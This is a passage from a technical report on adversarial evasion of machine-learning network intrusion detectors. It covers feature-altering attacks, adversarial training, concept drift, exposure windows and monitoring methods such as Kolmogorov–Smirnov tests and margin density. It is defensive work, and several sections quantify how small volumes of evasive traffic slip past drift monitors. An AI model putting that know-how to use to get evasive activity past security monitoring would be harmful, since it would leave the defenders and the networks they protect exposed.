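The last definition also counts altered harmless traffic, which can push the rate either way. Here it makes the danger look half as large. If 600 of the harmless flows had started to raise alerts, the rate would have been 39%, although false alarms do not help an intruder get past the detector. The operator wants to know how many of the attacks the detector now catches it would miss once they are altered, and the third definition measures this most directly.

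### Test sets that contain only attacks

Many evasion tests contain only altered attacks. A detector that raised an alert for every flow would score perfectly on such a test, because there would be no harmless flows to cause false alarms. An early version of *A Three-Axis Stress Test* had this flaw, and the published version corrects it by including 15,000 unaltered harmless flows alongside 15,000 altered attacks.

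The test compares XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that reads each flow record as a line of text. Both trained on flows from UNSW-NB15. The altered attacks in the table have moved a fifth of the way towards the average harmless flow. (The language model's first two detection rates follow from its published F1 scores and false-alarm rates.)

| Test | XGBoost: detection | XGBoost: false alarms | RoBERTa: detection | RoBERTa: false alarms |
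|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, unaltered attacks | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Same network, altered attacks | 45.1% | 0.6% | 94.5% | 0.8% |
| Different network, unaltered attacks | 87.1% | 27.5% | 87.1% | 77.6% |

RoBERTa kept a high detection rate against the altered attacks without raising more false alarms, so it did resist them in this test. On the other network, the two models detected the same share of attacks, but RoBERTa also raised alerts on more than three-quarters of the harmless traffic. Testing only on attacks would have made the two models look equal.

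Many papers report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

RoBERTa's F1 score on the other network was 0.658, slightly below the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every flow, since half the flows in that test set were attacks. The problem is obvious from the false-alarm rate, but the F1 score looks mediocre but usable on its own.

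Testing at a single attack strength can also mislead. XGBoost's F1 score was 0.62 when attacks had moved a fifth of the way, rose to 0.82 at two-fifths and fell to 0.66 at seven-tenths. The paper suggests this happened because the flows crossed different trees' splits in different directions.

This does not make the language model the safer choice. It processed only hundreds of flows a second, while XGBoost processed about a million. The language model would be fast enough for the invented network, which averages 12 flows a second, but not for a busy one. The researchers trained RoBERTa only once per condition and used part of the test data to pick its best version. They also created the attacks by editing features, so it is unclear whether real traffic could reproduce them.

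### Adversarial training

When a test does find a weakness, the operator can change the training data, the features or the model. Adversarial training changes the data. The defender generates evasion attacks against their own model, labels the altered flows "malicious" and trains the model on them along with the ordinary examples. In the thorough version, the defender generates new attacks at every training step, because the old ones lose their force as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as two nested problems:

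minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner part finds the allowed change *δ* that causes the greatest error *J*, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce that error.

Retraining a detector to catch altered attacks can also cause false alarms. The two-feature detector from earlier scores flows as 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* − 1, and an attack altered to (1.1, 0.1) passed with a score of −0.06. If retraining lowers the alert threshold to −0.1, the detector will catch that attack, but it will also flag a harmless flow at (1, 0.2), which scores −0.08.

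Adversarial training can greatly reduce evasion by attacks like those in the training data. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, training a detector on two kinds of attack that respected the links between features cut their success rates from 19.8% to 0.8% and from 59.7% to 3.9%. Generating the 12,666 training examples took 40 minutes for one attack and 44 for the other. Alatawi combined several adversarially trained models and cut the average success rate of eight attacks from 41% to 3%. However, all eight attacks came from a single surrogate model, and the test did not include an attacker who searched for weaknesses in the hardened combination itself.

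Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras report less encouraging results in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. They used FGSM and two iterative versions of it to turn 250,000 malicious flows into about 3.5 million evasive examples, then retrained three neural networks on them. They tested the retrained networks on evasive flows that other methods had generated against the original networks. Depending on the network and the task, 38% to 53% of these flows still evaded detection.

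They also tried a vote, in which a flow counts as harmless only if all three networks classify it as harmless. Before retraining, the vote was harder to evade than a single network. But when the task was to sort traffic into harmless and malicious, 82% of the flows that had fooled the vote still fooled it after retraining, perhaps because they had already got past three different models.

Retraining raised the vote's detection rate on unaltered attacks from 95.4% to 95.6% but lowered its precision from 96.4% to 94.3%. Given the share of attacks in the data, the false-alarm rate must have risen from about 0.7% to 1.1%. On the invented network, that would add about 4,000 false alerts a day, while the higher detection rate would catch one more malicious flow every five days. Zhang and colleagues used the 2018 data before other researchers corrected it, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful.

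Earlier studies disagree similarly. Alatawi's review lists several in which adversarial training helped and one, by Piplai and colleagues, in which it did little against FGSM. The attacks may explain part of the disagreement. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* notes that many defences collapse against stronger attacks designed for them. A hardened model therefore needs retesting with attacks prepared against it, including at least one method not used in its training.

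A more realistic version of the same remedy uses the variants from the test network. If a variant evades the detector, the operator can add its flows to the training data, as Verkerken and colleagues did successfully with password guessing. The operator then needs a different variant for the final test, because the detector has been trained on the first one.

### Features that attackers cannot easily alter

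An attacker gains nothing by changing a number that the classifier ignores. The Perturb-ability Score puts this into practice by rating each feature from 0, for one that an attacker cannot usefully change, to 1. It is the geometric mean of five factors:

score = (*s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × *s*<sub>3</sub> × *s*<sub>4</sub> × *s*<sub>5</sub>)<sup>1/5</sup>

- *s*<sub>1</sub> is 0 for addresses, port numbers, protocols and other fields that the connection needs in order to work, and otherwise 1.
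- *s*<sub>2</sub> rises from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for one with 255 or more.
- *s*<sub>3</sub> is 0.5 + 0.5 / 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of other features that are strongly correlated with this one.
- *s*<sub>4</sub> is 0 for a feature that describes the server's replies or other connections, unless it is correlated with something the attacker controls. In that case it is 0.5 or 1.
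- *s*<sub>5</sub> is 0.5 for averages and similar statistics, which the attacker can shift only by changing the whole flow, and otherwise 1.

If any factor is zero, the score is zero. The longest pause between the packets a client sends, if it is correlated with one other feature, has factors of 1, 1, 0.75, 1 and 1 and scores 0.94. The average size of those packets, if it is correlated with three other features, has factors of 1, 1, 0.5625, 1 and 0.5 and scores 0.78. Scores of 0.87 and above count as high, so a feature can score high with one factor of 0.5 if the others are 1. By this measure, 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 and 31 of the 88 in the improved 2018 data are easy to alter.

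Detectors trained only on features that scored 0 performed almost as well as detectors trained on every feature. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network's F1 score fell from 0.956 to 0.954. On recorded malware traffic, blind packet padding evaded a support vector machine 22.5% of the time over TCP and 39.4% over UDP when the detector used every feature, but never when it used only the features that scored 0.

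This result follows almost automatically, because padding alters packet lengths and the classifier no longer reads them. It is harder to tell whether an attacker can change the remaining features, which include the region of the destination address and the service that the port number indicates. Someone attacking a company's web server cannot change the server's location, but the malware on the laptop contacts the intruder's own server, and the intruder can rent another in a different country. The score is also limited because it considers changes to an existing connection, whereas an intruder who runs the attack differently may get different replies, as happened in Verkerken and colleagues' password-guessing test.

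The near-perfect detection also comes mostly from laboratory data, in which a flow's destination may reveal how the researchers laid out their network. An operator should repeat the comparison on their own traffic before dropping the other features.

A version that needs no retraining replaces the easily altered features with a neutral value, such as their average in the training data. It stopped the two attacks that had evaded a detector 19.8% and 59.7% of the time, reducing their success to zero. But it can also make detection much worse. On the malware traffic, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 30.6%, though adjusting its threshold and probabilities recovered much of the loss. Detectors trained with the neutral values in place did not have this problem, so retraining is usually worthwhile.

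### Simpler models

elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether a neural network's design could make it harder to evade without any added defence. *A No-Defense Defense* describes about 2,200 experiments on the improved 2018 data. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features from 12 to 123, and the activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input. The simulated attacker knew the whole model and used FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, made little difference, but the other three choices did:

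- Attacks succeeded more often as the number of layers grew, with every activation function and every attack method.
- They also succeeded more often as the number of features grew beyond 30.
- Networks with ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input, resisted better than those with the smoother functions Tanh and ELU.

The best combination had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU. Attacks that made the largest change succeeded against it less than 30% of the time. The same attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against adversarially trained ReLU networks with four or five layers and all 123 features, and nearly always against the Tanh and ELU versions of those networks.

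The simple network trained in about 8 seconds, compared with 37 for the largest, and its F1 score on unaltered traffic was 0.995. Reducing the features further, to 12, was a mistake because the one-layer network then missed about 5% of ordinary attacks.

The low success rate could mean that the simple network is robust or that the attacks were too weak to find its errors. For ReLU, the paper's explanation suggests that the attacks were too weak. Where a neuron outputs zero, its slope is also zero, so the attack loses the gradient that it follows. This effect, called gradient masking, hides evasive inputs from a gradient search without removing them. Flat scores stalled Biggio and colleagues' search on PDF files in much the same way. An attacker could instead search by trying inputs, or prepare the attack on a Tanh network and transfer it, but the study did not test either method.

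The effects of depth and feature count are more convincing. Greater depth made evasion easier with Tanh and ELU too, so ReLU's zero slopes cannot explain the effect. More features make evasion easier because many small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. With the same average weight per feature, a linear score can shift about four times as far with 123 features as with 30.

Even so, the comparison with adversarial training is uneven because it compares a shallow network with 30 features to deep networks with 123. Nobody tested the shallow network with adversarial training, and the two defences may work better together. Even when attacks failed, they often reduced the shallow network's confidence considerably, so an operator who set a high threshold to limit false alarms might have missed some of those flows.

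All of the attacks in the study used the gradient to edit features directly, in any combination, so the results don't cover host-space changes. The neural network that Verkerken and colleagues tested failed after one such change, and a model with fewer layers would have had no more examples of the new version to learn from. A simple model is still a sensible default because it has few drawbacks and retrains faster, but it cannot replace running attack variants on the test network.

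### Acceptance checklist

A detector is ready to deploy when the operator can confirm every item on the checklist. Each later version of the model also needs to be checked against the version it replaces.

| Check | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| Threat model | It names the attackers, what they can alter and what feedback they get, and the team wrote the pass marks before the test. |
| Data | The test traffic is later than the training traffic. Some of it comes from the operator's own network, and any public data is the corrected version, without duplicates or conflicting labels. |
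| Features | No feature merely identifies the machines in a laboratory. The operator has a list of the features that an attacker can change. |
| Threshold | The team set it on harmless flows from the training period, with about 100 false alarms or more behind the estimate. |
| Workload | On later traffic, analysts can handle the number of false alerts per day, not just the percentage. |
| Attack variants | Each attack type ran in several variants, at least one of them absent from the training data. Someone confirmed that every variant worked. |
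| Feature extraction | The test used the same software and settings as production. |
| Results | The report gives detection and false-alarm rates for each variant, and the number of runs that raised at least one alert. |
| Calculated attacks | The team tried several strengths and at least one method that needs no gradients, and discarded impossible flows. The success rate counts only attacks that the detector caught before the change. |
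| Hardening | After each change to the data, features or model, the team repeated the whole test, including the false-alarm rate. |
| Known gaps | For every variant that still gets through, another control covers it, such as the server's login records, or a named person has accepted the risk. |
| Records | The team has stored the model, the threshold, the test traffic and the results. |

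## Why a detector that never changes loses ground

A detector that meets every item on the acceptance checklist is ready for the traffic and attacks of the day it passed. If it never changes, it then loses ground for three reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others. Once an intruder finds a variant of an attack that evades the detector, that variant keeps working wherever the same model runs. Traffic drifts, but the decision boundary and the threshold do not change. A successful evasion also raises no alert, so without other evidence the detector appears to be working.

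### A variant that works keeps working

A static detector always gives the same features the same score. Suppose the intruder changes the malware on the laptop so that its connections' score drops from 0.83 to 0.66, below the threshold of 0.70. Identical connections will still score 0.66 a year later. If left unchanged, the models that missed Verkerken and colleagues' altered password-guessing attack would have kept missing it.

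Intruders have more reason to spend weeks searching for a variant if they can use it more than once. If 200 hours of work produce a variant that gets past the detectors of 50 organisations, the search takes four hours per target. This could happen when a vendor sells one model to many customers. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Gmail's file classifier worked far more often when prepared on an exact copy of the target than on a single surrogate, so customers who share identical copies of a model are especially exposed.

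A fixed model also helps an intruder who learns slowly. Without access to alerts, the intruder might get only occasional hints, such as a blocked connection in March and another in June. If the model has not changed, the intruder can combine the hints because both are about the same decision boundary, but after an update the March hint may be misleading.

Reuse has limits. Customers can choose different thresholds, so a connection that scores 0.66 passes at 0.70 but raises an alert at 0.60. A product that learns partly from each customer's traffic will also have a slightly different boundary at each site. The more organisations a variant is used against, the better the chance that one of them discovers it by some other means. The vendor could then correct the model, but only customers who install updates would benefit.

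### Traffic moves while the boundary stays put

Drift can weaken a detector even if no intruder is trying to evade it. When harmless traffic changes, the first effect is usually more false alarms. At its medium setting, the invented detector produces about 1,000 false alerts a day and 99 real ones. Suppose the company moves its files to an online storage service, and the large uploads raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The detector now produces about 3,100 alerts a day. If the analysts can still open only 1,100 and pick them at random, they will see about 35 of the 99 real ones, even though the detection rate hasn't changed.

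This can happen within a week. *FlowXpert* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious traffic in networks of connected devices, trained a model on traffic from March 1, 2021, and tested it on traffic from the following three weeks. On March 8, the model still classified 96.21% of harmless traffic correctly, but its detection rate had fallen to 43.65%. By March 22, its accuracy on harmless traffic had also dropped significantly. The paper calls the 96.21% acceptable, but on the invented network it would mean about 38,000 false alerts a day.

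Attacks change as well, and a supervised detector may be poor at detecting those that appear after its training. *IDSForge* (2026) simulated this with CIC-IDS2017, which covers five days of traffic. It retrained two supervised detectors after each day on all the labelled flows so far, and tested them each time on attacks from the whole week. After Tuesday, the first day with attacks, their F1 scores were 78.57% and 63.29%. They caught up with the paper's own detector only after training on the full week.

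That detector learns what harmless traffic to each server looks like, and scored 97.55% after training on Monday's traffic alone. The paper argues that harmless traffic to a server is largely known and stable, while future attacks are not. This is probably true over five days on a laboratory network, but harmless traffic has little time to change in a week. The approach also fell short on unfamiliar attacks in Zaro's tests.

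Longer records exist for a related problem, detecting the throwaway web addresses that malware generates to reach its server. *DRIFT* (2026) collected such addresses from 2017 to 2025, trained three supervised detectors on the data up to a given year and tested them on later years. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the addresses from later malware. Detectors trained on data up to 2023 began with low error rates, but these rose rapidly on data only one or two years newer. The paper concludes that retraining once a year brings a short-lived improvement at best.

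How fast a static detector declines also depends on its features. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* scores each feature by how much its statistics change from one period to the next and how far they have moved from their starting point. The second measure is meant to catch slow drift in one direction, which never causes a large change between periods. The researchers compared sets of features on UGR16, a public collection of traffic from an internet provider, using retained expectancy, their measure of how well detection lasts. At the last test interval, the features chosen for stability scored 0.60, features that describe groups of machines that communicate with each other scored 0.52, and ordinary NetFlow features scored 0.38. Most learned detectors rely on ordinary flow features, the lowest-scoring set.

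### Blind changes on top of drift

An intruder can't tell whether drift has already weakened the detector, and may alter the traffic anyway. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) studied this situation in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, using public recordings of several years of traffic in a real organisation with more than 300 hosts (connected machines). They altered the malicious packets without using any knowledge of the detectors, then compared each altered attack with its original. They ran two studies, one covering 8 days and the other 4 years, with 48 detectors in all.

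Detection was lower for the altered attacks overall, so blind changes further weakened detectors that drift had already affected. But some changes made the attack easier to catch, as could happen with the invented detector. Suppose a newer version of the laptop's malware scores 0.62 because it differs from the versions in the training data. The intruder, unaware of this, pads the packets, which raises the score to 0.74. The connection now triggers an alert, which it would not have done without the padding.

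Apruzzese and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say the question is still open. All the traffic came from one organisation, so the balance between changes that help the intruder and changes that backfire could differ elsewhere. Backfires also give an operator little protection, because an intruder who makes many attempts needs only some of them to pass.

### Android apps over thirteen years

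Public collections of network traffic rarely cover enough time to show how a fixed model ages, but malware collections do. Two studies from 2026 used them to compare fixed models with models trained on more or newer data. Their results show how drift can affect a classifier, but the percentages don't carry over to an intrusion detector because the studies tested malware files, not network traffic.

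*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested seven types of classifier on harmless and malicious Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020. It used two kinds of features, those taken from what an app declares, such as the permissions it asks for, and counts of the requests the running app made to the operating system. Some models were trained on a single year of apps and tested on later years without an update. Others were trained on all the years up to a certain point, or on the latest three.

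The simulated attacker used FGSM on a simple linear surrogate to alter app features, then tried the altered apps on the real classifiers. As the gap between training and testing grew, accuracy on altered apps tended to fall further below its level in a test within the training year. The rank correlation between the gap and this loss was 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss. In some configurations, accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones, so the models were becoming more sensitive to evasion as well as less accurate.

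The gains from more training data were mixed. These are the results for apps run on real phones:

| Features | Training data | Unaltered apps classified correctly | Altered apps classified correctly | Correct answers that the attack reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the app declares | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| What the app declares | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| What the app declares | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |
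| What the app does when run | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| What the app does when run | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |
| What the app does when run | Latest three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.5% |

With declared features, training on all years raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, but the attack also reversed a larger share of the correct answers. With features from running apps, the extra years made the models considerably worse. Results from emulated phones showed the same trend. The paper concludes that cumulative retraining reduces the damage from drift without removing it, but these figures support that conclusion only for declared features. One explanation it offers is that old apps train the model on behaviour that no longer occurs.

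Even the models trained on all the years up to a given point were tested on apps from later years, sometimes much later. The comparison therefore measures the value of training on a longer history more than that of updating frequently.

The attack was also artificial. It changed about five of the 166 declared features, and nobody checked whether an app with those changes would install and run. A second attack method almost never succeeded, but only because rounding its changes to valid feature values removed most of them, so the researchers rightly do not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

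### A static model against one retrained every month

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested regular updates more directly, using Windows malware. Canale trained a boosted-tree model on three months of harmless and malicious program files, then tested it on each of the next eleven months without changing it. Canale retrained a second version every month. For both, the threshold was set on training data so that 0.1% of harmless files would exceed it. The table shows the six months for which the paper gives full figures.

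| Month | Static: detection rate | Static: false-alarm rate | Retrained: detection rate | Retrained: false-alarm rate | Malware from families absent from the static model's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| January 2020 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% | 1.8% |
| February 2020 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| May 2020 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% | 11.9% |
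| July 2020 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% | 18.1% |
| September 2020 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% | 11.7% |

The clearest case for retraining is September, when it cut the share of malware missed from 3.8% to 0.5% and barely changed the false-alarm rate. By then, new families made up about a tenth of the malware, and the static model detected 89% of them. In July, retraining reduced the share missed by as much, but it tripled the false-alarm rate.

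In February, retraining lowered the detection rate from 98.6% to 95.9% and cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.03%. Suppose 100,000 new files arrive, 100 of them malicious. The static model would catch about 99 and raise about 620 false alarms, while the retrained one would catch about 96 and raise about 30. Many teams would prefer the second result. The two models may also have separated malware from harmless files about equally well, with the threshold falling at a stricter point for the retrained one. The lower detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that the update was a mistake.

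Canale also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy that gives the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The static model's AUC never fell below 0.9986 in eleven months, even in February, when the false-alarm rate was six times its target. AUC depends on how well a model ranks files, not on the threshold, so a detector can have a nearly perfect AUC while its fixed threshold produces far more false alarms than intended.

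The ranking itself failed on other files. Most of the macOS malware in Canale's training period came as universal binaries, single files that run on two types of processor, and none of the harmless programs did. A model that read file headers learned this difference and reached an AUC of 0.999. In the newest two weeks only 17% of the malware was universal, and the AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The drop came from a change in how the malware was packaged, and nothing suggests that the malware writers were trying to evade this model.

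### A missed attack raises no alert

Suppose another intruder enters the invented network and sends 40 flows a day using an attack variant that the detector misses. The detector still raises 1,000 false alerts and 99 real ones a day, so 9% of its alerts are still real. But its detection rate has fallen from 99% to 71%, because it now catches 99 of 140 malicious flows. Nobody can calculate this rate from the alerts alone, because that requires knowing how many malicious flows raised no alert.

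Other accuracy measures can mislead in the same way. If the team assumes that every flow without an alert was harmless, it will count the 40 evasive flows as 40 correct decisions. An automatic update that waits for measured accuracy to fall would then never start. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* makes the general point that updates triggered by falling accuracy are no more reliable than the model whose accuracy they track. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes a detector trained on a fixed snapshot of traffic as one that "decays silently after deployment".

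Drift in harmless traffic is much easier to notice than drift in attacks, because analysts soon complain about the extra false alerts. An operator who responds only to these complaints might raise the alert threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. That would shorten the queue, but the detector would then miss an attack variant scoring 0.75 that it used to catch.

An operator who wants to find missed attacks needs evidence from outside the detector, such as the SSH server's record of failed logins.

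### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the first use of an evasive variant and the moment when an updated detector can catch it. It has four parts:

exposure window = time to notice + time to label + time to retrain + time to check

Noticing means realising that the detector is missing attacks. Labelling means finding the flows involved and marking them malicious so that the model can learn from them. The team then retrains the model and checks it before putting it into use.

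Suppose the 40 evasive flows a day continue for the whole window, because the intruder moves from machine to machine or because others use the same variant. If the team takes 45 days to notice, 5 to label, 1 to retrain and 4 to check, the window lasts 55 days and 2,200 flows get past the detector. The table compares this case with some ways of shortening the window.

| Change | Notice | Label | Retrain | Check | Window | Evasive flows that pass |
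|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 5 days | 1 day | 4 days | 55 days | 2,200 |
| Retraining is instant | 45 days | 5 days | 0 days | 4 days | 54 days | 2,160 |
| Labelling and checking take half as long | 45 days | 2.5 days | 1 day | 2 days | 50.5 days | 2,020 |
| The team notices within 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 1 day | 4 days | 15 days | 600 |

Faster retraining alone saves little time, because computing the new model is the shortest step in updating a detector. Even nightly retraining would not help much if nobody had noticed the evasive flows, because none of them would be labelled malicious in the training data. But with labelled examples the improvement can be large, as it was when Verkerken and colleagues retrained their models on the altered password-guessing attack.

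In the last row, where the team notices quickly, labelling and checking take up 9 of the 15 days, so further savings would have to come mostly from them. Retraining can also become slow if it uses an organisation's entire traffic history. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* describes this as infeasible for a security operations centre, because the history grows without limit, labels are expensive, and attacks go undetected during each retraining.

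The table leaves out another benefit of noticing the problem. The team can disconnect an infected machine or block the intruder's server the same day, without waiting for a new model. The rest of the window then matters mainly for other machines and other intruders who use the same variant.

The number of flows is also only a rough measure of the harm. The attacker Microsoft described at the internet provider spread to other servers within minutes. A detector that misses such an attack will not protect the first victim, whether the window is 15 days or 55. A shorter window mostly limits how often the variant works afterwards.

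With a static detector, the window never closes. Even if the team notices the attack on the fifth day and labels every flow, the model does not change. At 40 flows a day, 14,600 would get through in a year unless another control stopped them.

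## Monitoring a deployed detector for evasion

The team in the exposure-window example took 45 of its 55 days to notice that the detector was missing attacks, so monitoring can save the most time at that stage. Because an evasive flow raises no alert, the team has to look for it outside the alert queue. It can compare recent traffic with older traffic, study the scores of flows that raised no alert, consult a second model, look for repetition from one machine, or use records from other systems.

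Basic monitoring takes little effort. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) suggests tracking the number of alerts per day, the distribution of scores, the alert rate for each service, and the results of manual checks on a sample of alerts. It also recommends recording ordinary traffic for at least 24 to 48 hours to estimate the false-alarm rate. Of the four measures, only the score distribution includes flows that raised no alert. The others can still hint at evasion, and a fall deserves as much attention as a rise. If a server's SSH alerts drop from 30 a day to 2 while its SSH connections increase, an intruder may have found a variant that evades the detector.

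### Changes in the traffic as a whole

A drift test compares recent values of a feature with values from a reference period, often the training data. One common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value *v*, write *F*<sub>ref</sub>(*v*) for the share of reference flows whose feature is at or below *v*, and *F*<sub>now</sub>(*v*) for the same share among recent flows. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

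*D* = max<sub>*v*</sub> |*F*<sub>ref</sub>(*v*) − *F*<sub>now</sub>(*v*)|

With *n* reference flows and *m* recent ones, it reports a change at the usual 5% significance level when

*D* > 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*))

Suppose 90% of the invented network's flows used to send 10,000 bytes or fewer, but only 86% do after the company moves its files to an online storage service. *D* is then at least 0.04. With a million flows in each sample, the limit is about 0.0019, so the test detects a change immediately.

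The intruder's forty evasive flows in a million can shift either share by at most 0.00004, about a fiftieth of the shift needed to set off the test. To set it off alone, the intruder would have to send roughly 1,900 flows a day, all with unusually high or unusually low values. Other statistics computed over all the traffic have the same weakness. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) note in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* that methods of this kind follow a rare class poorly because it makes up so little of the data.

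Dividing the traffic into smaller groups makes evasion easier to detect. Suppose one server normally receives 300 SSH connections a day and all 40 evasive flows are aimed at it. They can shift a share by up to 0.12, which exceeds the limit of about 0.075 that applies if the team compares the day with a month of earlier connections. But every added group or feature means more tests. At the 5% level, testing 80 features daily would produce about four false alarms a day on a network where nothing had changed, and testing them separately for 50 servers would produce about 200.

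Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, reduce the number of irrelevant alarms by weighting each feature by its importance to the classifier:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*s*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how far feature *i* has drifted, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its importance weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, a detector might have three features: bytes sent, with a weight of 0.5 and a drift of 0.1; duration, with 0.45 and 0.2; and the time-to-live counter, with 0.05 and 1.0. The plain average of the drifts is 0.43, mostly because of the time-to-live counter, which the classifier hardly uses. The weighted sum is 0.19.

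They developed the method on a year of traffic from an internet provider, using a classifier that recognises more than 100 types of service rather than attacks. A model retrained whenever the test detected drift stayed much more accurate than one left alone. They found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test became oversensitive above about a thousand flows, so for larger samples they switched to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values have moved. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) pairs the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with the population stability index, which adds up the differences between two histograms, in the hope that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

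All of these choices make drift alarms more relevant, but they don't make 40 flows easier to find. Weighting may also hide a change in a feature that the classifier ignores but that would have revealed the intruder.

### The share of traffic near the threshold

An intruder who makes the smallest change that works ends up close to the decision boundary, so an increase in traffic there might be a sign of evasion. Margin density is the share of flows in the region where the classifier is uncertain:

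margin density = flows in the uncertain region / all flows

The definition of the region depends on the model. For a linear support vector machine, the region contains every flow whose score, *w*·*x* + *b*, is between −1 and 1. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it usually contains flows whose probability of being malicious is between 0.25 and 0.75. A detector with a threshold of 0.70 needs a region centred on 0.70 instead of 0.50. A decision tree gives no useful measure of uncertainty on its own, so the defender trains a group of trees on random subsets of the features and counts the flows on which they are divided.

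The 2017 paper turns margin density into a drift alarm called MD3, which works as follows:

1. Split the training data into parts, train on all but one and measure the margin density on the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives an expected value, MD<sub>ref</sub>, and a standard deviation, σ<sub>ref</sub>. The same runs give an expected accuracy and its standard deviation.
2. For each new flow, set *S* to 1 if the flow is in the uncertain region and to 0 if it isn't. Then update a moving average, MD<sub>*t*</sub> = *λ* × MD<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − *λ*) × *S*, where *λ* = (*N* − 1)/*N* and *N* sets how many recent flows dominate the average.
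3. Suspect drift if |MD<sub>*t*</sub> − MD<sub>ref</sub>| > *θ* × σ<sub>ref</sub>. The operator picks a sensitivity *θ* between 0 and 3.
4. Have people label the next *N* flows. If accuracy on them is more than *θ* standard deviations below its expected value, retrain the model on those flows. Otherwise, treat the alarm as false.

The alarm responds to a fall as well as a rise, because drift can also empty the uncertain region.

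Margin density was much better at ignoring harmless changes than comparing histograms of every feature. In the paper's tests on four security datasets, it raised two false alarms and the histogram comparison raised seven. On NSL-KDD, an old intrusion detection dataset, a model that never changed was 79.6% accurate. A model updated using margin density reached 89.4% with labels for 7.9% of the data, and labelling all the data gave 90.1%.

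Attacks are far rarer on a real network than in NSL-KDD, though, and this undermines both MD3's alarm and its confirmation step. Suppose 5,000 unalerted flows a day on the invented network score just below the threshold, including 32 of the 40 evasive ones. Even if flows arrived at random, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 71, so an extra 32 would not stand out. If the alarm did go off, the confirmation step would probably cancel it, because 2,500 consecutive flows, the number labelled for MD3 on NSL-KDD, would contain 0.1 evasive flows on average. The labelled sample would show no loss of accuracy, and the team would record a false alarm.

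MD3 also misses changes that happen far from the boundary. In one of the paper's artificial examples, every feature shifted at once and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density moved by only 5. The paper describes such drift as rare in practice. That assumption is less safe against an intruder, because running an attack differently can change many features together.

Another option is to track the average of all the scores. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *STRAL*, do this with the ADWIN algorithm, which keeps a window of recent scores and raises an alarm when the averages of the window's older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain. They stress that a change in scores doesn't prove that the relationship between features and correct labels has changed. Updating the model can also shift the scores, even if the traffic stays the same.

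### Which flows to check by hand

The 32 evasive flows that disappear in a daily total are much easier to find by checking individual flows. On the invented network, about a million flows a day raise no alert, and 40 of them are evasive. Suppose analysts can check 200 flows a day without error. If they choose at random from all the unalerted flows, they find an average of 200 × 40 / 1,000,000 = 0.008 evasive flows a day, or one in about 125 days. If they choose at random from the 5,000 unalerted flows nearest the threshold, which include 32 of the 40, they find an average of 200 × 32 / 5,000 = 1.28 a day and have about a 72% chance of finding at least one on the first day.

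Searching near the threshold helps only if the evasive flows score close to it. Attacks of a kind missing from the training data may score far below it, and the search would then miss them.

| How analysts choose 200 flows | Found per day if 32 of 40 are near the threshold | Found per day if all 40 are far from it |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all unalerted flows | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| At random from the 5,000 nearest the threshold | 1.28 | 0 |
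| 150 from the nearest 5,000, 50 at random | 0.96 | 0.002 |

If a team mixes the two methods, the 50 daily random checks would still take about 500 days on average to find one of the far flows. Random checks that find nothing also give only weak reassurance. A team that made 200 a day for a year and found nothing could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 41 evasive flows per million. An intruder sending 40 a day could still be present.

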